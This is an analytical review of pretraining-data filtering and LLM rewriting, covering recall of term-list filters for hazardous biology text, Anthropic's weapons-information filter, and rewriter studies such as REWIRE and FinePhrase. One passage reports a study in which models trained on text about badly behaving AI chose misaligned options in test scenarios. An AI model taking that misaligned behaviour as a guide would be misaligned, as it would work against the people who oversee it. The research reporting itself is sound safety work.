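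The paper's main text gives all 24,453 papers as the source of the list, but its appendix gives only the 15,231 in the training split. The difference matters for the evaluation because a list drawn from every paper would have included terms from the test papers.

A script searched every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the corpus without further checks. These made up 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 90.64% of the documents for the annealing stage, a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text.

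The remaining documents could go to ModernBERT-Large, a small open-weight model that the team had trained as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. It processed long documents in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold. This favours recall, but it gives long harmless documents more chances to be flagged by mistake.

O'Brien and colleagues combined the two stages in several ways. Their strong filter removed every document the list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. Their weak filter handled the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier on the annealing data, removing 4.96% of annealing documents. Using the classifier in both stages, with a threshold of 0.5, removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

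Building and running the whole filtering pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, even with the classifier used in both stages.

### Where the 98% recall comes from

People labelled only part of the data behind these filters. The test split shows the mix.

| Source of the document and its label | Target | Not target |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the WMDP collections, chosen by the test's makers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
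| Rewrites of such papers by a Llama model, with the original's label | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The classifier's training data had similar sources, with about 37% from the WMDP collections, 32% rewrites and 30% web pages. People didn't judge every document in the WMDP collections individually, because the makers of WMDP picked the general biology papers partly by excluding certain keywords. Humans therefore judged what counts as a target in scientific papers and little else.

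On the WMDP documents and rewrites, the term list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. With the web pages included, recall was 98.21% and precision 44.02%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the pipeline probably removes the vast majority of target documents.

The web pages can't support that conclusion, because the team only asked Llama to label pages that the list had already flagged, so the list's recall on them is necessarily 100%. Of the 9,782 targets in the first two groups, the list caught 98.02%, or about 9,588. Adding the 1,027 web pages and counting them all as caught gives 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21%, so the small rise in recall comes from how the team collected the pages.

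A term list can also flag the rewrites easily. The team wanted the test to include more than research papers, so it had the model turn papers into lectures, articles and exams. But the prompts for lectures and articles required the model to keep all technical terminology, which is what the list matches. A journalist or a forum user might explain the same material in everyday words, which the list could miss.

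The results are still good evidence that the list recognises unseen papers from the collection that supplied its terms, but they are little evidence of how well it works on web text. O'Brien and colleagues tuned the 40% rule on a validation split and don't state whether the reported figures come from that split or the test split. The two splits are almost the same size, so the arithmetic above is consistent with either.

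The Llama-labelled pages are more useful for estimating precision. Across all splits, Llama labelled about 74,900 pages, 11% of them as targets. If these pages are typical of those the list flags, nearly nine in ten documents that the strong filter removed from pretraining were harmless by Llama's standard, even though Llama was prompted to label borderline cases as targets.

The term list in Deep Ignorance had 44% precision at 98% recall on a test mix in which 36% of documents were targets, and precision depends on that share. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures as the performance of the Deep Ignorance classifier, but O'Brien and colleagues report neither precision nor recall for the ModernBERT stage.

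The researchers read some of the removed documents and found that even the weak filter had thrown out a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the pandemic, a news item on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. They acknowledge that the false-positive rate is probably high. They also say they never measured the filters on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

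### The term list limits the whole pipeline

When a classifier only reviews what a term list has flagged, the pipeline catches a document only if both stages do:

combined recall = recall of the list × recall of the classifier on targets the list flagged

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 target documents. If the list flags 90% of them, 900 go to the classifier. If the classifier recognises 95% of those, the pipeline removes 855, for a combined recall of 85.5%. The list misses 100 documents and the classifier misses 45. A perfect classifier would raise recall only to 90%, because the 100 documents missed by the list would never reach it.

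Testing the classifier on flagged documents would give 95%, but would leave out the 100 documents that were lost because they were never flagged. All the web pages in the Deep Ignorance test set were flagged, so they can't reveal this loss either. The strong filter doesn't use the classifier, so it avoids the second loss, but it still can't catch documents that were never flagged.

The alternative is to run both stages on everything and remove whatever either one flags. In the example, if the two stages' misses were independent, both would miss only 10% × 5% = 0.5% of the targets, so recall would be 99.5%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a classifier trained largely on the papers that supplied the terms will tend to miss the same kinds of document as the list. The filter would also remove every document that either stage flagged wrongly.

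Having ModernBERT read every document might have been feasible. It used about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to read the flagged documents, roughly a twelfth of all documents, in both training stages. If the rest were about as long, reading everything would have taken around 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 3% of the computation used to train the model. That is substantial for a small research group, but modest for a filter meant to miss nothing.

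To find out what the list misses, someone has to read documents that it passed. Biologists could label a random sample of these documents and multiply the share that are targets by the total number passed. This gives an estimate of how many targets the list missed, which can be used to estimate its recall.

About 375 million pretraining documents passed the list. Going by Llama's labels, about 11% of the 34.5 million flagged documents would be targets, so the list caught about 3.9 million. If recall were 98%, about 80,000 targets would have slipped through, or one in every 4,700 passed documents. A sample of a few hundred passed documents would almost certainly contain no targets, whether recall was 98% or much lower. When a sample of n documents contains no targets, the error rate could still be about 3/n, so such a sample would support the following conclusions.

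| Passed documents read, with no target found | Targets that could still be missing | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 million | 78% |
| 3,000 | 375,000 | 91% |
| 14,000 | 80,000 | 98% |

Reading 14,000 documents is a lot of work for specialists, but a builder can reduce the number by sampling more heavily from groups likely to contain missed targets and reweighting the results. Documents with exactly one listed term probably contain more missed targets than those with none, and so do passed documents that the classifier would have flagged. The sample still has to include some documents that look harmless to both stages, because otherwise the check can't find targets that both stages miss.

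Counting whole documents can also hide misses, because a long and mostly harmless page may contain one relevant paragraph, but a single label must treat the whole page as good or bad. Rathi and Radford compared removing medical documents with removing individual medical tokens. Their document classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on web text, measured against labels from the closed model Claude Sonnet 4. Yet models with 1.8 billion parameters learned far more medicine after document filtering than after token filtering. An unfiltered model could match the document-filtered models' medical predictions with about a thirtieth of the training compute, and the token-filtered models' predictions with less than one seven-thousandth.

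### What the trained models show

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens from each version of the data. On 868 WMDP-Bio questions selected to be hard to guess, accuracy fell from 43.0% without filtering to 35.4% with the strong filter and 34.0% with the weak one. Random guessing would score 25%. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of target text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

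The team argues that such low scores on WMDP-Bio suggest the filter's recall is high enough. The argument has some merit, because if the filter had missed most of the relevant text, the models would probably have learned more of it. In a second version of the test, where models rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

But the scores don't show whether recall was 98% or, say, 90%. A second stage can only return documents to the corpus, yet with the two-stage filter on both the pretraining and annealing data, accuracy on the hard-to-guess questions was 35.3%, almost the same as with the strong filter. The remaining ten points above chance may come from missed documents or, as the team suspects, from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, gets 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

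Every step also uses the WMDP collection. Its papers supplied the terms, the classifier's examples of targets and the text for the fine-tuning attacks, and some were sources for test questions. If a hazardous subject is missing from the collection, the filter may miss it, and the test has no questions that would reveal this. This gap matters more here than it would for other filters because this one is meant to catch all hazardous text.

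The filtered models could also use a passage containing the answer about as well as the unfiltered one when the team put it in the prompt. Later work suggests that filtering may offer less resistance to fine-tuning than the earlier result implied. In *DETER*, a model trained on text without medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which measured question answering rather than text prediction, but it shows how much the apparent resistance depends on the test.

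### Anthropic's filter, and a list of terms about AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a similar filter against information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On this set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm scored an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

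F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because it gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. A filter with 90% precision and 98% recall has an F1 of 0.94, and so does one with 98% precision and 90% recall, but the second would miss five times as many harmful documents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in the synthetic test but was the less useful component on the real training data. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second step after the small model. Models trained on the result did slightly better on harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Part of this failure is expected, because a second step that reviews flagged documents can only lower recall, but that doesn't explain why the score rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a short definition may be too crude to capture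 what counts as harmful.

Deep Ignorance also tested a list of names associated with such weapons as a parallel way to flag documents, but this brought no consistent improvement. The final filter, which used the small model alone, lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the distance to the 25% expected from guessing, without a significant loss on harmless tests. The team checked the filter's precision by reading samples of the flagged documents, and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. The paper describes no similar check of the documents that passed, so the accuracy that remains above chance could come from missed documents, from harmless science that helps with the questions, or from both.

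Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, also used a term list, but to study whether models behave worse after training on text about AI systems that behave badly. They wrote the list by hand and tested it on 529 documents they had labelled themselves, 230 of which described AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and the final list flagged 9.30%.

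This is a design target, not an error rate. Anyone can reach 100% recall on known documents by adding terms until the list catches them all. Even if the list caught all of 230 new documents, its miss rate could be about 1.3%. Tice and colleagues say that they gave up precision for recall and that such a list is probably unsuitable for production.

Before any later training in how to behave, models trained on filtered text chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained on unfiltered text. But keeping the unfiltered text and adding about 1% synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate to 9%. A builder concerned with behaviour may therefore be able to outweigh what a filter misses by adding such documents. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something comparable for knowledge by adding documents with deliberately false biology, and found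 no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

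## REWIRE and FinePhrase, two answers to how strong a rewriter must be

Strict filters such as those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM throw away most of a crawl. A builder who runs short of good text can have a language model rewrite pages, to get a second version of the good ones or to make some of the bad ones usable. Rewriting takes far more compute than scoring, because the model writes hundreds of tokens for each page instead of a single number, and the compute needed rises with the size of the model. Two large projects, REWIRE and FinePhrase, used rewriters with 70 billion and 1.7 billion parameters respectively.

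### WRAP, the starting point

Both projects build on WRAP, a method that Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, rewrite passages from C4, an older web corpus, in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or question-and-answer. They limited passages to 300 tokens because models often lost information when rewriting longer ones.

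They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts of original and rewritten text. A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rewrites averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for C4 alone. Doubling the C4 to 170 billion tokens didn't help (47.3%). The team estimated that rewriting made training about three times as fast.

Maini and colleagues argued that a rewriter can be small because the facts are already in the source. In their comparison, rewrites from Mistral-7B and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better results than those from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. T5-base, a much smaller and older model, did clearly worse, but its rewrites were still better than no rewrites.

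### REWIRE and the case for a large rewriter

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, wanted the rewriter to contribute its own knowledge. Their method, REWIRE, starts from pages that have passed RefinedWeb's rules but not DCLM's quality classifier. They give each page to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, describe it as a draft by an AI assistant, and instruct the model to identify the draft's purpose, reason about that task as an expert would, make a plan and write an improved version. They also instruct it to use details from the draft where they are useful, remove digressions and write at least as much as the original. For the page about Cornish tides, Llama would first have to decide whether the purpose was to explain tides or to rent out cottages.

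A fastText classifier, a fast and simple model that looks at words and short phrases, then scores the rewrites, and the builder keeps the top 10%. The classifier's training data combines the same kinds of good examples used for DCLM's classifier with random rewrites as bad examples.

The next table shows average scores on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would score and 100 is perfect. "Filtered pages" are the 10% of pages that DCLM's classifier ranked highest.

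| Size of trained model | Filtered pages | Filtered pages and rewrites | Filtered pages from a crawl twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewrites helped more than doubling the crawl did. The 3-billion model's result used a mix with 40% rewrites, and an equal mix gave only 36.4. For the largest model, accuracy on MMLU rose from 32.6% to 44.7%. About 82% of the rewrites came from pages that DCLM's filter would have discarded, so most of the added text was recycled.

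Nguyen and colleagues say they chose a 70-billion-parameter model because the method relies on the rewriter's knowledge and reasoning. They didn't compare it with smaller models, so their results don't show whether the method needs one that large.

Their examples show how much the rewriter may add. One source page is machine-made gibberish that keeps repeating the phrase "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tidy guide with three numbered methods for putting a spreadsheet into OneNote, a note-taking program. Every instruction in the guide came from Llama, because the page contained none. Llama invents most when the source contains little useful information. When the team measured how similar the rewrites were to their sources, the least similar pairs tended to have sources that were short, uninformative or a jumble of unrelated items such as product listings.

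The team acknowledges the risk of invented content and suggests adding filters for truthfulness. As indirect reassurance, they report that rewrites raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%. But a model's score can rise even if some of its training text is false.

### FinePhrase and its twelve prompts

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared prompts, rewriters and source texts in the same setup, generating over a trillion tokens. Most of the team works at Hugging Face, and their source pages come from FineWeb. In the standard experiment, Gemma 3 1B, an open-weight model from Google, rewrote pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored at 4 or 5. The team then trained a student, a new model with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten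 and half original.

Eight of the prompts came from earlier projects, including REWIRE. The team wrote the other four, which ask for a maths problem, a table, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) or a tutorial.

| Training text | What the rewriter has to produce | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | A word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table | A table, then one question and its answer | 14.83 |
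| Diverse QA pairs | Up to eight questions with answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | Likely questions from readers, in order, with answers | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | A step-by-step guide | 14.30 |
| Continue | More text in the same style | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrite | REWIRE's reasoning and improved version | 13.72 |
| Distill | A condensed paraphrase | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia | A paraphrase in encyclopedic style | 13.14 |
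| Knowledge list | A list of facts | 13.11 |
| Summarize | A summary | 13.01 |
| Extract knowledge | Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | | 13.77 |
| High-scoring FineWeb pages, no rewriting | | 11.82 |

The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks in six groups and are only useful for comparing datasets. They can't be percentages of correct answers, because the DCLM student scores 7.42 on PIQA, where guessing between the two choices would get about 50% right.

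Niklaus and colleagues mainly compare the prompts with DCLM, and only the first five beat it. This is the right comparison for a builder who could simply download DCLM. To measure what rewriting adds, though, the baseline should be the unrewritten source pages, which 11 of the 12 prompts beat. Even a plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase beat them by 1.3 points.

### The plateau, and where it starts

The team then ran the maths prompt with Gemma 3 models of five sizes. The next table adds results on two of the benchmarks. SQuAD v2 asks questions about a short passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. The third column is the average without SQuAD v2.

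| Gemma 3 rewriter | Average | Average without SQuAD v2 | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 11.65 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 12.17 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 12.83 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 12.51 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 12.68 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that going beyond a billion parameters brings no benefit. The average score supports this, but the 1-billion-parameter model ranks first only because of SQuAD v2. Without that test, it ranks behind all three larger models, and scores level off at 4 billion parameters instead. Scores on GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the prompt's task, rise with every increase in model size. Scores from repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the small differences among the larger models mean little.

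The team reports that REWIRE's prompt is an exception. With that prompt, student models scored 13.29, 13.73, 14.58, 14.33 and 14.24 as the Gemma rewriter grew from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team suggests that a prompt with several steps requires a more capable model. Even with this prompt, scores did not improve beyond 4 billion parameters, although the largest Gemma is less than half the size of REWIRE's Llama.

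The team also tested whether poor pages need a stronger rewriter. They compared the 1- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models on four prompts, using both high- and low-scoring source pages. The larger model did better in only two of the eight comparisons, and only one of those two involved low-scoring pages.

Other studies also find a plateau, but disagree about whether a billion parameters is enough. DatologyAI, a data curation company, tested Llama rewriters of three sizes in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). Students averaged 45.5% without rewrites, 47.3% with those from the 1-billion model, 48.8% with the 3-billion model and 49.2% with the 8-billion model. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which studies training on only 200 million tokens of web text, rewrites from a 1-billion Llama model were not useful and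 sometimes did harm, while increasing the rewriter from 8 to 70 billion parameters brought no significant gain. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that rewriters above about 8 billion parameters don't necessarily produce better training text.

None of these comparisons supports using a 70-billion-parameter rewriter, but a builder who picks one with a billion parameters should test it first. The right size seems to depend on the prompt and on how much original text there is, and it may also depend on the model's training. With the tutorial prompt, students trained on text from SmolLM2, Hugging Face's family of small models, scored 12.69, 14.45 and 15.88 with rewriters of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The last is the largest SmolLM2, so it's unclear at what size the scores would level off.

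A plateau could also come from the student, if a small model can't make use of better text. Niklaus and colleagues report that their key findings held for students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. In 72 runs, they compared high-scoring FineWeb pages alone with an equal mix of those pages and tables written by SmolLM2 1.7B. The mix raised scores by 4.71 points for students with half a billion parameters and by 5.23 for the largest. The benefit of rewriting didn't fade as students grew in these runs, but they all used the same rewriter.

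### What the smaller rewriter saves

For the finished dataset, the team used SmolLM2 1.7B with the four new prompts, which produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours on H100 GPUs. REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours, which is 24 times as many in total and almost 30 times as many per token. Much of the difference comes from Llama's larger size, but Llama also had to write out its reasoning before each improved version.

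A reduction of this size lets more groups use the method. A university group might be able to get 14,700 GPU-hours, but 352,000 would keep 100 GPUs busy for nearly five months. In their own experiments, Niklaus and colleagues found that moving to a rewriter with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time and usually lowered the score. They recommend working on the prompt before trying a bigger model.

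### Why the original text has to stay

All three projects mix rewrites with original pages, and get worse results when they don't. In REWIRE's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites alone averaged 31.7, well below the 36.2 from training on filtered pages alone. The next table shows FinePhrase's four prompts with Gemma 3 1B as the rewriter.

| Prompt | Rewritten text only | Half original pages |
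|---|---|---|
| Maths | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Rewriters produce tidy text. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on such text were much worse at predicting philosophy papers and old books, and they point to the tags, special characters and writing styles that rewriting removes. Users also make typing errors, so a model needs some untidy text in its training data. Repeatedly training models on one another's output can narrow the range of text further, as a later section explains.

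Original pages seem to support a wider range of abilities than Niklaus and colleagues suggest. They say the pages mainly restore common-sense abilities, as measured by WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag. When the pages were left out, scores on PIQA and HellaSwag fell slightly for all four prompts, but other tests account for more of the difference in the averages. SQuAD v2 dropped from 50.20 to 40.95 for the FAQ prompt and from 45.49 to 33.88 for the tutorial prompt. For the table prompt, most of the loss came from the two benchmarks grouped under table understanding.

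The choice of original text also affects the scores. With the tutorial prompt, students scored 7.71 on HellaSwag when the original half of the mix was high-scoring FineWeb pages and 8.87 when it was DCLM. Even FineWeb pages that the classifier had scored 0 or 1 gave 8.75. High-scoring pages without any rewrites gave only 7.51, so part of the common-sense weakness that the team attributes to rewritten text comes from filtering for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had seen the same weakness in FineWeb-Edu.

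There is no agreed proportion of rewrites to include in training data. Kang and colleagues measured how quickly a model learns to predict text. Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than those trained on web text, but with larger amounts of data, models trained on a mix with one third rewrites learned 5 to 10 times as fast. The best share settled at about 30%. In FinePhrase's experiments, benchmark scores peaked with 60 to 80% rewrites. The two results are compatible if rewrites help more with answering test questions than with predicting ordinary text.

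Rewriting doesn't make poor pages as useful as good ones, either. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, high-scoring original pages combined with tutorials made from low-scoring pages scored 12.99. This beat the 11.82 from the high-scoring pages alone, which supports REWIRE's idea of recycling, but tutorials made from high-scoring pages scored 14.30. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese, found a larger gap. With 7-billion-parameter models, rewriting good sources added 3.4 points on a set of 44 tasks, and rewriting poor ones added 0.5. The pattern was weaker and less consistent with a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

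### Better text, or text shaped like the test

Some of the gain may come from the format of the rewrites. SQuAD v2 presents a passage, a question and an answer, and FinePhrase's table prompt produces a table, a question and an answer. With SmolLM2 as the rewriter, the table prompt raised the SQuAD v2 score 18.72 points above DCLM's, while the HellaSwag score fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn readers to distinguish the general quality of training data from "benchmark-format alignment".

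REWIRE's experiments contain a similar case. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on pages followed by questions and answers, taken from Nemotron-CC, scored 38.0% on MMLU, while the model trained on REWIRE's best mix scored 27.4%. Yet REWIRE's model had a slightly higher average across 22 tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the Nemotron text helped on MMLU because that test consists of multiple-choice questions.

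Format probably isn't the whole explanation. When DatologyAI raised the share of conversational web text, such as forums and FAQs, from 3.67% to 50%, average accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%, much less than its rewrites achieved in other experiments. However, a forum thread resembles a test question less closely than a rewrite can. FinePhrase's gains are also unlikely to come from leaked benchmark questions, because fewer of its rewrites than source pages shared a ten-word sequence with the benchmarks (735 documents per billion tokens, compared with 841).

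To separate the two effects, a builder could put the same test questions in a form that none of the prompts produces, or measure how well the student predicts ordinary text. A gain that disappears under those conditions came mostly from practice for the test. Such practice adds no knowledge, but it can still be useful because people ask language models questions.

### Wrong sums and better scores

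Niklaus and colleagues also compared rewriters from six model families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites performed best, and those trained on Qwen 3's performed worst. To find out why, they examined 1,000 maths rewrites from each. Every Qwen 3 output had a separate problem and solution, as the prompt required. Only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, and its outputs ranged from 4 to about 4,000 tokens.

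The team's explanation is "template collapse", in which a rewriter's outputs become so alike that the student soon has little left to learn from them. Of Qwen 3's 1,000 outputs, 115 began with the same introductory text, while SmolLM2's most common opening occurred three times. In a larger audit of 10,000 outputs per family, the team compared only the first ten characters, which makes matches far more common. In the next table, the student scores are averages over all four prompts, while the other columns cover only the maths prompt.

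| Rewriter | Student's score | Different openings | Outputs with the most common opening | Outputs without any digits | Correct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 23.0% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 3,733 | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Granite 3 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 1.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 7.7% | 68.1% |
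| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 7,619 | 0.1% | 78.9% |

The first and last rows fit the explanation well, but the rows between them don't. Falcon 3 has the second-fewest openings and the second-best students, and Gemma 3 has almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but comes fifth. The team also reports a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and student performance. They mention that SmolLM2 has another advantage, since its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. A more direct test would be to vary the openings of Qwen 3's outputs, leave the rest alone and train another student.

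General ability doesn't explain the ranking of rewriters either. Of four larger models that DatologyAI compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores and produced the best training text, though all four were within a percentage point of one another.

The last column of the table shows that more than four in ten of SmolLM2's equations were wrong. If errors were independent, a solution with three equations would be entirely correct about 19% of the time with SmolLM2 and 49% with Qwen 3. Yet the students trained on SmolLM2's text did better overall than those trained on Qwen 3's, and even on GSM8K they scored 11.71 against 11.47. A 1.2-billion-parameter student trained on 21 billion tokens can do very little maths, so wrong sums in its training text hardly lower its score. They might do more harm to larger or longer-trained students, since Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn falsehoods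 if it sees enough fluent false statements.

The audit is even less informative about whether the outputs stayed on topic. Its only measure of this is the share of outputs without digits, and a text can contain digits without being a maths problem. In one published sample, SmolLM2 was given the maths prompt with a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. It asked who Williams was and answered with a short biography. The biography contains several dates and a count of buildings, so it would pass the digit check even though there is nothing to calculate.

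Another sample, an FAQ about heart monitors, defines cardiac output partly as "cardiac stroke volume and cardiac output combined". This is circular; cardiac output is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate. A student's average score would not reveal an error like this.

FinePhrase is good evidence that a rewriter with one or two billion parameters can raise the benchmark scores of small models using a fraction of REWIRE's compute. But those scores don't show that the rewriter's sentences are true, because the models that scored highest were trained on the text with the most wrong equations. Someone would have to check the rewrites against their sources to find out how many sentences are true.

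## FineMed and DataOrchestra, two ways of checking rewritten text against its source

A person or a model has to compare a rewriter's output with the source to find out whether the rewriter kept to the facts. Suppose a source reads: "The patient has no fever. A scan showed a 6 mm kidney stone. Ibuprofen may have eased the pain." A rewrite can go wrong in at least four ways.

| Failure | What the rewriter does | Example |
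|---|---|---|
| Invention | Adds something the source doesn't support | "A scan showed a 6 mm kidney stone, which a surgeon removed." |
| Omission | Leaves out something of substance | "A scan showed a kidney stone." |
| Altered negation | Turns a denial into a claim, or the reverse | "The patient has a fever." |
| False certainty | Turns a guarded claim into a firm one | "Ibuprofen eased the pain." |

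To find invented claims, a checker looks in the source for each statement in the rewrite. To find omissions, it does the reverse. A single word can alter a negation or add false certainty. A classifier that sees only the rewrite is unlikely to detect any of these errors, because a faulty rewrite reads as well as a correct one.

Two projects from mid-2026 compared rewrites with their sources. FineMed, which built a French medical corpus, audited a sample of finished rewrites. DataOrchestra used a large model to check rewrites while preparing training data for a small model.

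### FineMed and its filter for medical terms

In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built FineMed at the health technology company Doctolib. They collected French medical text from web pages, PDFs and Wikipedia to train encoders, small models that learn by filling in hidden words. Encoders do jobs such as finding drug names in patient records, rather than writing text.

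A hidden word teaches an encoder little medicine if it is an ordinary word on a chatty page, so the team wanted pages full of medical terms. They defined

medical-term density = characters in medical terms / all characters

A page of 1,000 characters, 120 of them in medical terms, has a density of 0.12. A small model trained on labels from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B marks the terms. Two more distilled classifiers sort pages by subject and score their educational value from 0 to 5, on FineWeb-Edu's scale adapted to medical training. People reviewed labels while the team developed the prompts, but the reported accuracy of all three classifiers is their agreement with Qwen3-235B. The model that marks terms has an F1 of 0.69.

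To compare filters, the team trained an encoder on 20 billion tokens from each version of the web pages and tested it on seven French medical tasks. For each task, they set the worst result to 0 and the best to 100, then averaged the scores across tasks. The table gives these normalised scores with their standard errors, which reflect variation between tasks. The last column is a plain average of the same results.

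| Pages kept | Normalised score | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All medical pages | 45.02 ± 15.47 | 64.6 |
| Educational value of at least 4 | 59.16 ± 10.10 | 65.9 |
| Biomedical and clinical subjects | 63.59 ± 13.27 | 65.9 |
| Medical-term density of at least 0.1 | 78.27 ± 6.21 | 66.5 |
| Density of at least 0.1 and educational value of at least 4 | 81.25 ± 4.02 | 66.7 |

The normalised scores, 78 for density and 59 for educational value, make a small difference look large. Filtering by density beat filtering by educational value on all seven tasks, but by only 0.04 to 1.85 points. About four fifths of density filtering's gain over the unfiltered pages came from one task, sorting cases by type of diagnosis, and the unfiltered pages did better on two tasks. Density is probably still the better filter for this kind of model.

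### A gate, a strict prompt and the pull of the genre

The team then had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, rewrite the pages. The model first checks whether a page has enough medical content to support a rewrite, and the pipeline discards pages that don't. In a test on a million pages, this step rejected about 27.5%. Discarding these pages saves computation and guards against invented content, because a model that has to turn a nearly empty page into a medical document may make up the contents.

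For each page that passes, the model proposes several pairs of genre and audience, such as a drug information sheet for pharmacists, and the pipeline picks one pair at random. The model is then given a second prompt to rewrite the page while preserving its meaning. It must copy doses, negations and words of doubt such as "suspected". It may not add diagnoses, values or medical terms, and it should leave out any section for which the source lacks information. However, it replaces names, addresses and other non-medical personal details with fictional ones.

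The choice of genre makes these rules harder to follow. The first prompt gives a blog about migraine treatment as suitable material for a clinical note, but a clinical note has places for findings that a blog rarely contains. The paper prints two example rewrites, and both go beyond their sources. One source is a story narrated by a newborn girl in intensive care, who mentions tubes everywhere. The rewrite, a specialist's note, turns the tubes into intubation and venous lines and adds strict bed rest, which the story doesn't mention. In the other source, an adviser on a forum about essential oils replies that swapping one oil for another seems quite feasible, and the rewrite records a "validated" change of dosage. The captions describe the first rewrite as preserving the medical content and the second as adding no clinical facts.

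### Results by rewriter

The choice of rewriter mattered far more than the choice of filter. The next table shows scores for encoders trained on rewrites of 100,000 pages. These scores are normalised as before but on a new scale, so they can't be compared with the filter scores. The last two columns come from an earlier screening test, in which Intellect-3, a model from another company, scored rewrites from 0 to 5 for avoiding invented facts and for keeping the medical content.

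| Rewriter | Normalised score | No invented facts | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pages) | 50.36 ± 7.29 | | |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.56 ± 2.44 | 4.71 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 89.30 ± 2.95 | 4.77 | 4.54 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 81.67 ± 5.32 | 4.72 | 4.19 |
| MedGemma-27B | 22.22 ± 6.33 | 4.67 | 4.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.35 ± 2.35 | 4.25 | 4.22 |

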